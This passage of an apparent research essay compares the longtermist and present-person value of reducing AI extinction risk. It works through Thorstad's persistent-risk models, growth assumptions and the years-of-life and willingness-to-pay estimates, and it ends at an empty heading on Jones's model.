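# How high background extinction risk narrows the gap between longtermist and present-person valuations of AI safety

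## Two ways to value a reduction in AI extinction risk

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Governments, companies and charities fund work meant to reduce this risk, and anyone deciding how much to spend must value, explicitly or implicitly, a small change in its probability. That value depends heavily on who counts. If only people alive today count, preventing an AI catastrophe is worth about as much as preventing any other disaster that would kill eight billion people. If everyone who might ever live also counts, the usual estimates are millions of times higher, and some are far higher still.

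Those higher estimates assume that humanity will last for an extremely long time if it survives the AI transition, the period in which people develop AI systems more capable than themselves and those systems become established in the world. But humanity also faces background extinction risk, the chance of extinction from every source other than the one being reduced, now and in later centuries. If that risk is high and stays high, the future that a safety programme can save is short on average, and the two valuations are much closer together.

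### One programme, valued twice

Suppose a programme of safety research would lower the chance that AI causes human extinction this century from 10% to 9%. That is a relative cut of 10%, but the example here uses the absolute cut, which is one percentage point. Nobody may ever know whether the programme prevented extinction, so the usual approach is to calculate its expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Taking one percentage point off the chance of losing something is therefore worth one hundredth of whatever would have been lost.

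In expectation, the programme saves one hundredth of the eight billion people alive now, or 80 million lives. Since each victim of extinction would lose only the rest of their life, years of life are a fairer unit. Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, assumed that sudden extinction would deprive each living person of about 40 years, while *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates 32.5. At 40 years each, the programme saves 3.2 billion years of life in expectation. This is its present-person value, which is the expected value of the risk reduction when only people alive today count.

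The programme's longtermist value is the expected value of the same risk reduction when all future lives count equally with present ones. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) uses a scenario from William MacAskill, a prominent advocate for future generations, in which ten billion people live on Earth at any time, each for a hundred years, and this continues for 500 million years. The scenario contains 5 × 10¹⁶ future lives. One hundredth of that is 500 trillion lives, or 5 × 10¹⁶ years of life, and adding the 3.2 billion years that belong to people alive today barely changes the total. Dividing the longtermist value by the present-person value gives the value ratio, here about 16 million.

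Both calculations use the same programme, catastrophe and rule for handling probability. They differ on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, summed over everyone who ever lives. An extra happy life adds to that sum, so the loss from extinction includes all the happy lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and never coming into existence is not bad for anybody.

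Philosophers have not settled whether person-affecting principles are correct. Derek Parfit thought them "deeply mistaken" but conceded that they are not obviously so, because it is natural to doubt that anything could be bad if it would be bad for no one. Ord (2020), in *Population ethics and existential risk*, an appendix to *The Precipice*, argues that such views often have counterintuitive implications, particularly about avoiding lives full of suffering, and concludes that preventing extinction is imperative even allowing for theories that treat it as a matter of indifference. The present-person value does not depend on resolving this dispute, since a government that answers to its current citizens could use the figure without holding any theory about the unborn.

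The total view does not by itself establish longtermism. Tarsney, in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, describes longtermism as the view that someone who wants to do as much good as possible should focus mainly on improving the very long-run future. Whether that follows from counting future people depends on how many there will be and how much anyone today can affect their prospects. A person can therefore accept the total view and still calculate that the far future carries less weight than longtermists suppose.

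### Why the gap is usually called astronomical

The best-known statement of how bad extinction would be is in the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984). Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he supposes most people think the opposite. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. Survivors of the first war could in time rebuild, and nearly all of human history would still lie ahead, whereas the second war would end that history.

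Parfit expected two groups to agree with this judgement. Classical utilitarians would agree because extinction would eliminate most of the possible sum of happiness. Others, who see little value in a mere sum, would agree because they care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements in these areas are probably still to come. The judgement therefore does not depend on the total view, although the total view makes it possible to calculate the size of the loss.

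The comparison depends on the survivors of the first war recovering. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, accept Parfit's ethics for the sake of argument but question this demographic assumption. If a population cut to 1% of its size never grew back, a 99% catastrophe would also destroy most of the future, and Parfit's second step, from that catastrophe to extinction, would be much smaller. This matters less for the AI programme, because its value comes from comparing survival with extinction. But it suggests that much of the argument depends on forecasts about what happens after the catastrophe.

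Bostrom's estimates of the loss are far larger because they include life beyond Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. Bostrom also considered minds running on computers, assuming that each star's resources could support 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷. On those assumptions, Bostrom estimated that about 10³⁸ potential human lives are lost for every century that settling the supercluster is delayed.

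Bostrom concluded from figures like these that safety matters more than speed in developing technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices can bring settlement forward by years or decades at most. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the chance of never settling other galaxies by one percentage point. Bostrom's maxim was therefore "Minimize existential risk!", where existential risk covers extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some people who share his concern for the far future dispute that priority. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that many other interventions rival existential risk reduction in expected value.

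Bostrom also estimated the value of reducing existential risk for only the six billion people then alive. On that count, it is "very important but not completely dominating", in the same range as work on poverty, hunger and disease. But Bostrom added that if advanced technology arrived soon enough to extend lives enormously, some people alive today might enjoy the settled universe themselves, and even a 1% chance of that could make the stakes for them astronomical. This would narrow the gap by raising the present-person value rather than lowering the longtermist one.

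### The premise that a saved humanity will last

All these totals come from multiplying a population by the length of time that physics or geology would allow it to continue. The Earth will stay habitable for a billion years, but people may not survive that long.

Tom Adamczewski, writing as Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, isolates the step where the problem enters. Informal arguments for reducing extinction risk often use what the manuscript, borrowing the term from Toby Ord, calls the trivial model:

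V = (1 − R) × A

Here V is the expected value of the future, A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential, and R is the total risk of extinction along the way. Since A is immense, cutting R by one percentage point is worth an immense amount. But R covers every century until that potential is reached, and a safety programme mostly changes the risk in one of them. The model includes no way to estimate R, and it is easy to mistake this century's risk for the total, which implicitly assumes that later centuries carry no extinction risk.

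Thorstad makes the same point by separating cumulative risk from per-century risk, the probability that humanity goes extinct in a given century if it has survived until then. If per-century risk stays constant at r, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N. At 20% per century, humanity has about an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and about a one in five billion chance of lasting a hundred. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need a per-century risk below about two in a million.

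Thorstad criticizes a later, supposedly conservative calculation that Bostrom made in 2013. It assumes that humanity stays on Earth, with one billion people alive at any time for a billion years, which gives 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom inferred that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The arithmetic is correct, and Thorstad does not call the claim strictly false. Thorstad objects that this seemingly tiny change in cumulative risk requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, to a level around a hundred thousand times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists estimate for the present century. Someone can therefore keep Bostrom's figure if they already believe that later centuries will be that safe, but not if they believe those centuries will be as dangerous as this one.

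A life in the year 3000 still counts for as much as a life today, provided humanity survives that long. According to *The discount rate is not zero*, Ord's *The Precipice* takes the same approach, discounting the future only by the "catastrophe rate", the combined rate of natural and human-made risks.

The two values are much closer under persistent high risk, the assumption that per-century risk stays at a level such as 20% indefinitely. Thorstad's recalculation at 20% cuts MacAskill's 5 × 10¹⁶ future lives to 4 × 10¹⁰, or about four centuries' worth of people. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ falls to four billion, half the number of people now alive. On MacAskill's population figures, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is now worth around 400 million lives, or 40 billion years of life. The present-person value is still about 3.2 billion years, so the ratio of the longtermist value to the present-person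 value falls from 16 million to roughly a dozen.

That figure depends on the population staying near its present size. Thorstad's recalculation for the whole Milky Way still leaves 4 × 10²⁵ expected lives at 20% risk per century, which would keep the gap astronomical. But the result is this large only because Thorstad, as a concession to longtermists, spreads the galaxy's eventual population evenly over time, as if the settlers were already there. The galaxy is tens of thousands of light years across, so filling it would take hundreds of centuries even at close to the speed of light, and a species facing that much risk would almost certainly die out long before. A very large population that appeared within a century or two, perhaps of digital minds, would be much harder to exclude from the calculation.

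### The argument and its origin

High extinction risk in later centuries shortens the future that humanity saves by avoiding an AI catastrophe. As that future gets shorter, the longtermist value of avoiding the catastrophe falls towards the present-person value. If risk instead becomes very low after the AI transition, the saved future is long and the gap between the two values is large.

The two valuations "converge" in the sense that the ratio between them falls from millions or more to perhaps ten or a hundred, but they do not become equal. A person who counts future generations would still value the programme in the example about twelve times as highly as a person who does not, which is enough to change many spending decisions.

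In *Pale Blue Dot*, a book from the 1990s, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilizations on many worlds discovering technologies powerful enough to destroy them. Some perish, while others limit what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils". Philosophers now use "time of perils" for the hypothesis that extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives.

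Ord (2014) later presented a simple mathematical model in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, an unpublished report. On this model, the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming", and Ord used it to identify what further assumptions would make the value vast. Adamczewski (2017) posted the first version of the manuscript on the long-term future that December. It builds on Ord's report and derives the counterintuitive result that removing a percentage point of risk today is worth more when the risk in later centuries is lower.

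Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, used this "Ord-Adamczewski model" to argue that high existential risk usually weakens the case for reducing it being astronomically valuable, unless risk will soon fall steeply. Many writers who consider risk reduction astronomically valuable also consider present risk very high, and they tend to offer the second belief as support for the first. A later version of the paper appeared in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* as *High risk, low reward*, and *How bad would human extinction be?*, from the think tank Rethink Priorities, has since extended Ord's model. Thorstad compared the value of risk reduction mainly with the worth of one century of human life and with the cost of saving lives through global health programmes. It can also be compared with what the same reduction is worth to people now alive, and the size of the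 gap between the two values depends on how much future remains in the model at each level of risk.

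## How constant extinction risk limits the expected value of the future

Ord, Adamczewski and Thorstad start from the same short formula for the value of humanity's future when extinction risk is constant. Thorstad calls it the Simple Model. Most later results in this debate come from changing one of its assumptions.

### The Simple Model

Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and that humanity faces the same probability of extinction, r, in every century. Nothing of value happens after extinction. Count a century only if humanity survives to the end of it. The first century is then worth (1 − r)v in expectation. The second is worth (1 − r)²v, because humanity has to survive both, and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum:

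V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …]

Each term in the bracket is the one before it multiplied by 1 − r. Multiplying the whole bracket by 1 − r therefore removes the first term and leaves all the others. The difference between the two versions is r times the bracket, and it is also just the missing first term, 1 − r. Dividing by r gives

V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries like the present one. At 1% it is worth 99 centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

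The sum has no end date, but at 20% risk it still comes to only four, because the chance of reaching distant centuries is so small. Adamczewski, writing as Sittler, gives a formula for how quickly the total accumulates. At 1% risk, half of it comes from the first 69 centuries. At 20%, about half comes from the first three centuries and nearly 90% from the first ten, so how long the Earth stays habitable makes almost no difference to the total.

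Centuries are a coarse unit because the model doesn't count the part of a century that passes before an extinction. A risk of 20% per century equals a hazard rate of about 0.22% per year. At a constant hazard rate M, the expected future is 1/M years, or about 450 years in this case.

### Relative and absolute reductions in risk

Suppose an action lowers extinction risk this century but doesn't change the risk in any later century. If humanity survives this century, it gets one century of value v and again faces a future worth v(1 − r)/r. Surviving this century is therefore worth the sum of the two, which is v/r.

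An absolute reduction of d raises the chance of survival by d, which makes it worth

dv/r

Averting an extinction that was otherwise certain (d = 1) adds an expected 1/r centuries of civilization, which is 5 centuries when r is 20% and 1,000 when r is 0.1%. Reducing the chance of that extinction by one percentage point adds a hundredth as much, or 5 years when r is 20% and 10 centuries when r is 0.1%.

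A relative reduction of f lowers the risk from r to (1 − f)r. In absolute terms this is a cut of fr, and when fr is multiplied by v/r, the r cancels:

fv

So halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk was 20% or 2%. At 20%, the action removes ten percentage points worth five years each, and at 2%, it removes one percentage point worth fifty years. Eliminating this century's risk is worth one century, v, at any level of risk. Thorstad points out that an action that cut the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and that lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

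The level of extinction risk does not affect the value of a relative reduction, and a higher level lowers the value of an absolute reduction. Both formulas therefore conflict with the natural thought that work on extinction risk matters more when the risk is higher.

Sittler prefers the relative measure because removing a percentage point of risk becomes much harder when few are left. Sittler quotes Ord, who concludes that either there is not much future to save or nobody can make a large difference to the chance of saving it, and that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes". Ord also thinks the benefit is roughly in proportion to the sacrifice required. Halving this century's risk might add half a century in expectation, but might also require people to give up new technologies or live with far more surveillance.

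The cancellation is exact only if the difficulty of removing a percentage point is inversely proportional to the risk, and there is no particular reason why it should be. A funder who already has an estimate in percentage points, such as the cut from 10% to 9% in the earlier example, can use the absolute formula without considering difficulty.

### AI risk now and other risks later

The Simple Model uses the same r for the risk that an action reduces and the risks that remain afterwards. For AI, these may differ greatly. Sittler separates this century's risk from the risk in later centuries, and the same approach can separate AI risk from all other risks this century.

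Let a be the chance that AI causes extinction this century and b the chance that something else does, and treat the two as independent. Let r be the risk in each later century from all sources, including later AI systems. Humanity survives this century with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and survival is worth v/r, so

V = (1 − a)(1 − b)v/r

If a safety programme lowers a by d, the gain is

d(1 − b)v/r

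The value of reducing AI risk by one percentage point doesn't depend on the initial risk, a, so it is the same whether a is 5% or 60%. With b and r both at 20%, averting an otherwise certain AI extinction adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 expected centuries, the figure behind the earlier estimate of 400 million lives per percentage point. With b at 2% and r at 0.1%, it adds 980 centuries.

The programme's value depends much more on extinction risk in later centuries than on the other dangers of this century. Those dangers reduce its value because some of the people saved from AI would die in another catastrophe anyway, but even a 50% chance of such a catastrophe only halves it. By contrast, the programme is a hundred times more valuable if r, the risk in later centuries, is 0.2% rather than 20%.

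High AI risk by itself is therefore no reason to think that AI safety work has low value. If humanity faces the AI risk only once and the programme reduces it by a fraction f, the gain is fa(1 − b)v/r, which rises with a.

Thorstad's result holds only if the high risk continues. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous because powerful technologies in general are dangerous has a reason to set both r and a high. But someone who thinks the AI transition is a single hazard, followed by safer centuries, can hold that a is very high and r is very low.

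### Cutting the risk in every century

The action considered so far affects only the present century, but some measures might last longer. In a passage Sittler quotes, Ord suggests that arms control methods developed for nuclear weapons might transfer to later dangers, and that stable institutions for handling new risks could be useful indefinitely.

Lasting effects help less than one might hope when risk is high. On the Simple Model, removing all risk for the next N centuries adds only N centuries to the expected future. A permanent relative reduction f lowers the risk in every century from r to (1 − f)r. Since v(1 − r)/r is the same as v/r − v, the gain is v/((1 − f)r) − v/r, or

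[f/(1 − f)] × v/r

If extinction risk is 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every future century is worth five-ninths of one century. A permanent 90% cut, which would bring the risk down to 2%, is worth 45 centuries. The value grows without limit as the cut approaches 100%, but *High risk, low reward* mentions no proposal that could eliminate extinction risk for all time.

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for Rethink Priorities, calculates how the value of reducing risk depends on how long the reduction lasts. When the risk is equivalent to 20% per century, a relative cut of 0.01% is worth 0.0001 years of present-day civilization if it lasts one year, 0.0047 years if it lasts 50, and 0.044 years if it lasts 2,000, which is almost as much as a permanent cut. Each additional year adds less value because there is less chance that anyone will still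 be there to benefit. Muñoz Morán suspects that effects rarely last more than 50 years, since political or technological change blunts them and somebody else would often have taken a similar step later.

### If later centuries are worth more

The assumption that every century has the same value is the easiest to challenge, because later centuries could have more people living longer and better lives. Thorstad tests several growth patterns. The Nth century is worth N times as much as the first under linear growth, N² times as much under quadratic growth, and N³ times as much under cubic growth. Cubic growth corresponds to settlers leaving Earth in all directions at a constant speed, since the volume of space they settle grows with the cube of time.

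The same sum applies, but each term is multiplied by N for linear growth, N² for quadratic growth or N³ for cubic growth. A relative reduction f in this century's risk is worth fv/r under linear growth, fv(2 − r)/r² under quadratic growth and fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ under cubic growth. The table gives the value of a 10% relative reduction, with the figures for the three growth patterns taken from *High risk, low reward*. The last column converts the results at 20% risk into absolute terms. A 10% relative cut in a 20% risk is two percentage points, so dividing by 0.02 gives the gain from averting an otherwise certain extinction, in centuries like the present one.

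| Growth in value | 10% cut, r = 20% | 10% cut, r = 2% | 10% cut, r = 0.2% | 10% cut, r = 0.02% | Centuries per averted extinction, r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 5 |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v | 25 |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v | 225 |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v | 3,025 |

Thorstad emphasizes how the values change across each row as risk rises. Moving from 0.2% risk to 20% makes the reduction a hundred times less valuable under linear growth, about 11,000 times less under quadratic growth and more than a million times less under cubic growth. Faster growth makes later centuries more valuable, so more is lost if humanity doesn't reach them. High risk therefore weakens the case for astronomical value more when growth is assumed to be faster.

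But the last column matters more for comparing longtermist and present-person valuations. Growth raises the gain from 5 centuries to 3,025 without any fall in risk, while the number of people alive today is the same in every row. High risk in later centuries therefore brings the two valuations close together only if value grows slowly or not at all. Sustained cubic growth can restore much of the gap even at 20% risk.

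About half of the 3,025 total under cubic growth comes from centuries after the sixteenth. Humanity has less than a 4% chance of reaching them, but each would be worth thousands of times as much as this one. The total also depends on growth starting immediately. If ten centuries of constant value came first, it would fall to about 330.

If value instead grows by a steady 25% per century while the risk stays at 20%, the two cancel exactly, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Every later century is then worth as much in expectation as this one, and the sum has no limit. With growth of 20% per century, the sum is finite and comes to only 25 centuries per averted extinction. Sittler notes that the world's population more than tripled over the last century, and that a population which doubled every century would offset even a 50% risk.

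A population growing at any steady percentage would eventually need more room than a sphere expanding at a fixed speed can supply. The sphere's volume grows with the cube of time, so Sittler takes cubic growth to be the most that physics allows in the long run. Muñoz Morán proves that if extinction risk settles at any level above zero, the expected value of the future is finite even in a universe that lasts forever, provided that value grows as a power of time or levels off.

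### Whether such growth is likely

Thorstad doubts that value will grow at close to these rates for long. Economic projections are a poor guide because exponential income growth gives absurd results when extended far enough. *High risk, low reward* calculates that if average income grows from about $12,000 today at an estimated 2.1% a year, it will exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Growth in wealth also differs from growth in well-being. Elon Musk is more than a million times richer than Thorstad, but Thorstad does not conclude that Musk's life is a million times better.

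The remaining factor is population, which is forecast to decline in the long run. Through most of history, people had more children when they had more food, so population grew with wealth. This is no longer true in industrial societies. Thorstad reports that global fertility has fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and that demographers are fairly confident that the world's population will peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no extinction risk. At ten billion lives per century, that is two or three centuries' worth of people, fewer than the Simple Model gives at a risk of 20%.

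Nobody can forecast fertility over thousands of years, and Thorstad presents these projections as uncertain. Fertility could recover if groups that have many children came to make up most of the population, or if technology made raising children much easier. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that washing machines, disposable diapers and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline so far. But even a modest chance of a reversal would add a lot to the expected total, so the projections are better evidence about what is likely than about the expected total.

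Settling space would not guarantee rapid growth either. Tarsney's model of the long-run future assumes that humanity expands in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, beginning within a millennium. On its central assumptions, spending a million dollars on the long-term future does more good than spending it on global health if extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad changes only the speed of expansion. Settlers on a new planet would have plenty of resources and little reason to leave, so each colony might take a thousand years to fill up before it sends people to the next star, about five light years away. The frontier would then move at a two-hundredth of the speed of light, and the long-term spending would do more good only if extinction risk were below about 0.15% per century.

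Both of these arguments are about humans who reproduce and migrate as people have in the past. Digital minds might not follow those patterns. If they are possible and their lives count, a society could copy them as fast as it could build the hardware. Thorstad accepts that digital populations designed to value expansion would be far more likely than humans to use most of the room available, and says that attention to population dynamics makes scenarios with digital minds more important. On some views, this attention might even favour the safety of digital populations over that of humans, an implication Thorstad leaves to the reader.

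A commenter on the forum version of Thorstad's paper objected that its growth models have the wrong shape. The commenter argued that a civilization that wanted resources would expand extremely quickly and then run out of places to go, so its value would follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. The commenter suggested that the present century might have less than a billionth of the value a century could eventually have. Thorstad replied that the paper had not considered logistic growth and invited the commenter to work it out.

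Suppose that value per century jumps to K times its present level after this century and stays there. If extinction risk is 20% per century, averting a certain extinction is then worth 1 + 4K centuries at the present level of value. That is 5 centuries if K is 1 (no growth), about 4,000 if K is a thousand, and about four billion if K is a billion. Muñoz Morán has since modeled growth as a full logistic curve, with a constant risk equivalent to 20% per century. With the parameters chosen there, a small cut in risk lasting one year is worth about 360,000 times as much as it would be without growth, while cubic growth multiplies its value by less than 700. The logistic figure depends on how high the ceiling is and how soon value approaches it, and nobody has good evidence on either.

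The argument from high risk is seriously limited because constant risk restricts how long the future lasts, but not how much can happen in a few centuries. A civilization certain to destroy itself within ten thousand years could still contain far more lives than have existed so far, if it learned to create them quickly. Keeping the two valuations close together requires assuming that later centuries will hold roughly as much value as this one, or at least that any very rapid growth in value will come too late for a species at such risk to reach it.

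### Errors in earlier estimates

Thorstad thinks that several well-known estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk are mistaken because they leave out parts of this arithmetic. One problem is the use of cumulative risk, as in Bostrom's claim about reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Thorstad also objects that the present generation has little control over cumulative risk. Suppose humanity aims for an average risk of one in a million per century, and this generation runs a risk of one in ten. To restore the average, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all. Each would have to make sacrifices that mostly benefit people born later, and no generation can punish a later one for breaking an agreement to keep risk low.

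Ord replied in the comments when Thorstad's paper appeared on the same forum. Ord agrees that lasting a billion years requires very low risk, but denies that Bostrom made a mistake. Ord argues that the intervention need not lower the risk that far itself, as long as there is some chance, perhaps one in a million, that the risk will fall that far for other reasons. The intervention then keeps humanity alive to benefit. Ord also thinks such low risks are possible, because the nautilus, a shelled relative of the squid, belongs to a family that has survived for about 500 million years.

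Thorstad has shown that Bostrom's figure depends on an unstated belief about later centuries, and Ord has shown that this belief can be quite weak. The Simple Model cannot settle how much weight a small chance of very low risk deserves, because it uses a single known r and so leaves out uncertainty about r.

The other problem is leaving out background risk. Thorstad's main example is a 2017 paper on biosecurity by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1%, and assumed that humanity would otherwise continue for a million years with ten billion people. On one of their three estimates of biological risk, each year of life saved costs between $18 and $50. Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so the spending looks like very good value.

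The calculation counts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, as saved whenever a biological extinction is averted. Thorstad instead assumes a total risk, r, of 20% per century from all causes. If the 1% cut applies in every century, a unit of risk reduction gains about 1/r², or 25 centuries, and the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 per year of life. If the cut applies only to the present century, the gain falls to 1/r, or 5 centuries, and the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. With the highest of the three estimates of biological risk, this last range is instead $250 to $1,000. Thorstad compares these figures with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities.

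The result depends heavily on the 20% background risk. At a background risk of 1% per century, 1/r² is 10,000, the same number of centuries that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed, so adding background risk doesn't change their estimate if the cut in risk is permanent. If the cut lasts only one century, the cost is between $1,800 and $5,000.

Thorstad also objects that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the frequency of biological catastrophes and the length of the future separately, then multiplied them. A world in which such catastrophes are common also has a short future, so the product of the two averages can be too high even when each average is correct. Ord found this objection more interesting than Thorstad's main ones.

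Ord does not accept that leaving out a high background risk was a mistake. A million years is about the lifespan of a typical species, and Ord considers it more contentious to assume that the risk will stay high. Even a one in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would by itself raise humanity's expected lifespan above a million years. Ord also objects to Thorstad's title, which alludes to a chapter by Parfit about errors in moral reasoning. Ord thinks Thorstad is disputing forecasts of risk and population, not the moral mathematics.

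Ord and Thorstad agree about what follows if risk stays high. In his reply to Thorstad, Ord repeats a point from *The Precipice*, that the expected benefit of avoiding a catastrophe soon would then fall "from 'overwhelming' to just 'large'". It would begin to approach the value of protecting people who are already alive. Ord adds that some people consider that value large enough to justify the work without any mention of future generations.

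## What the same risk reduction is worth to people alive today

The value of a safety programme to people alive today depends on how many there are, about eight billion, and how long they can expect to live. This makes it much more stable than the programme's longtermist value, which can change a millionfold with assumptions about growth and later extinction risk. Researchers calculate the present-person value either by counting the years of life people would lose to extinction or by estimating how much people would pay to reduce their own risk of death.

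### Years of life lost

Gregory Lewis made an early estimate in 2018, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy at birth of 70.5 years. The difference is 32.5 years per person, so if everyone died immediately, 247 billion years of life would be lost. This is probably too low, because life expectancy at birth includes people who die young, and someone who has already reached 38 can expect to live past 70.5. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, subtracts a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy of about 73 and rounds the result to 40 years.

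Lowering the chance of immediate extinction by one percentage point is worth a total of between 2.6 and 3.2 billion years of life to the eight billion people alive today.

Lewis also estimated the cost per year of life saved. The estimate assumes that extinction risk from all sources is 1% this century, spread evenly over the years, and that spending $1 billion in a given year would cut that year's risk by a relative 1%. This would save about 330,000 years of life in expectation. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Lewis put the average cost at $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000, which is good value by the standards of health spending in rich countries.

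If the risk were 10% rather than 1%, the same relative cut would save ten times as many years of life, at a tenth of the cost per year. In the Simple Model, the longtermist value of a relative cut is the same at every level of risk. But for people alive today, the cut is worth more when the risk is higher, because a higher risk hardly shortens their lives.

### When the catastrophe would happen

These figures assume that extinction would happen soon. Someone who counts only people alive today has less reason to worry about a catastrophe in 2090, because most of those people will have died of other causes by then.

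A rough model shows how quickly the loss to people alive today shrinks the later a catastrophe happens. Suppose their remaining lifetimes are spread evenly between zero and 80 years, with an average of 40. After t years, a share 1 − t/80 of them are still alive, with an average of (80 − t)/2 years left. A catastrophe at that point would take (80 − t)²/160 years of life per person, averaged over everyone alive today. That is 40 years if it happens immediately, about 35 if it happens in five years, 22.5 in twenty and 10 in forty.

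If the catastrophe is equally likely at any time in the next hundred years, people alive today would lose an average of about 11 years of life each. The programme that cuts this century's AI risk from 10% to 9% is then worth about 850 million years of life to them, rather than 3.2 billion, and the value ratio is nearly four times as high.

Lewis thought extinction risk was probably lower in 2018 than it would be later in the century, which would reduce the present-person value further. But some person-affecting views count everyone who will exist whatever we do, including people not yet born. On such a view, planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer harms the people it eventually kills, and a catastrophe in a hundred years harms everyone alive at that time. The loss would be somewhat smaller than if the catastrophe happened today, only because the population will probably be older.

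Recent AI forecasts make timing much less important. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than use the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts are about AI's capabilities, and any catastrophe might come years later. But even if it came five years from now, the average person in the rough model would still lose 35 of the original 40 years. The full estimate of about three billion years per percentage point is therefore a reasonable starting point for AI risk.

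### What people would pay

Governments often value safety measures based on what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate this figure from surveys and behaviour. US government agencies rely mainly on the extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs.

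Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They take three of Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

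At a constant rate, this is about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying in one this decade is at least 5/9 of 1.85%. Subtracting a little for people who will die of other causes first gives about 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

More than half of this 17% comes from AI, the risk that the safety programme reduces, and the figure also includes nuclear wars that humanity would survive. It therefore measures something different from the 20% per century in the examples of persistent high risk. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential at about one in a thousand. For people alive today, a war that killed five billion would be more than half as bad as extinction, so the present-person value depends much less than the longtermist value on whether anyone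 survives.

Shulman and Thornley also spread the risk evenly over the century. They acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI might be more than a decade away, which would make their estimate for this decade too high. The newer forecasts suggest that this period is closer, which would make the estimate too low. If all of Ord's 10% AI risk fell within the next ten years, each American's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe would be at least 5.6%.

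Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount the total at 7% a year for ten years because the benefit comes later than the cost. This gives a benefit of $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion.

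These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

The weakest part of the calculation is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support the figure of 0.1 percentage points mainly by calling it a low bar, since it requires only that the package prevent a catastrophe in one in a thousand worlds like this one. Most of the money would also go to defence against pandemics, while AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion. The calculation therefore provides little evidence about whether AI safety research works, but it does show that a reduction of that size is worth hundreds of billions of dollars to the present population of one country.

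### Jones's model of safety spending

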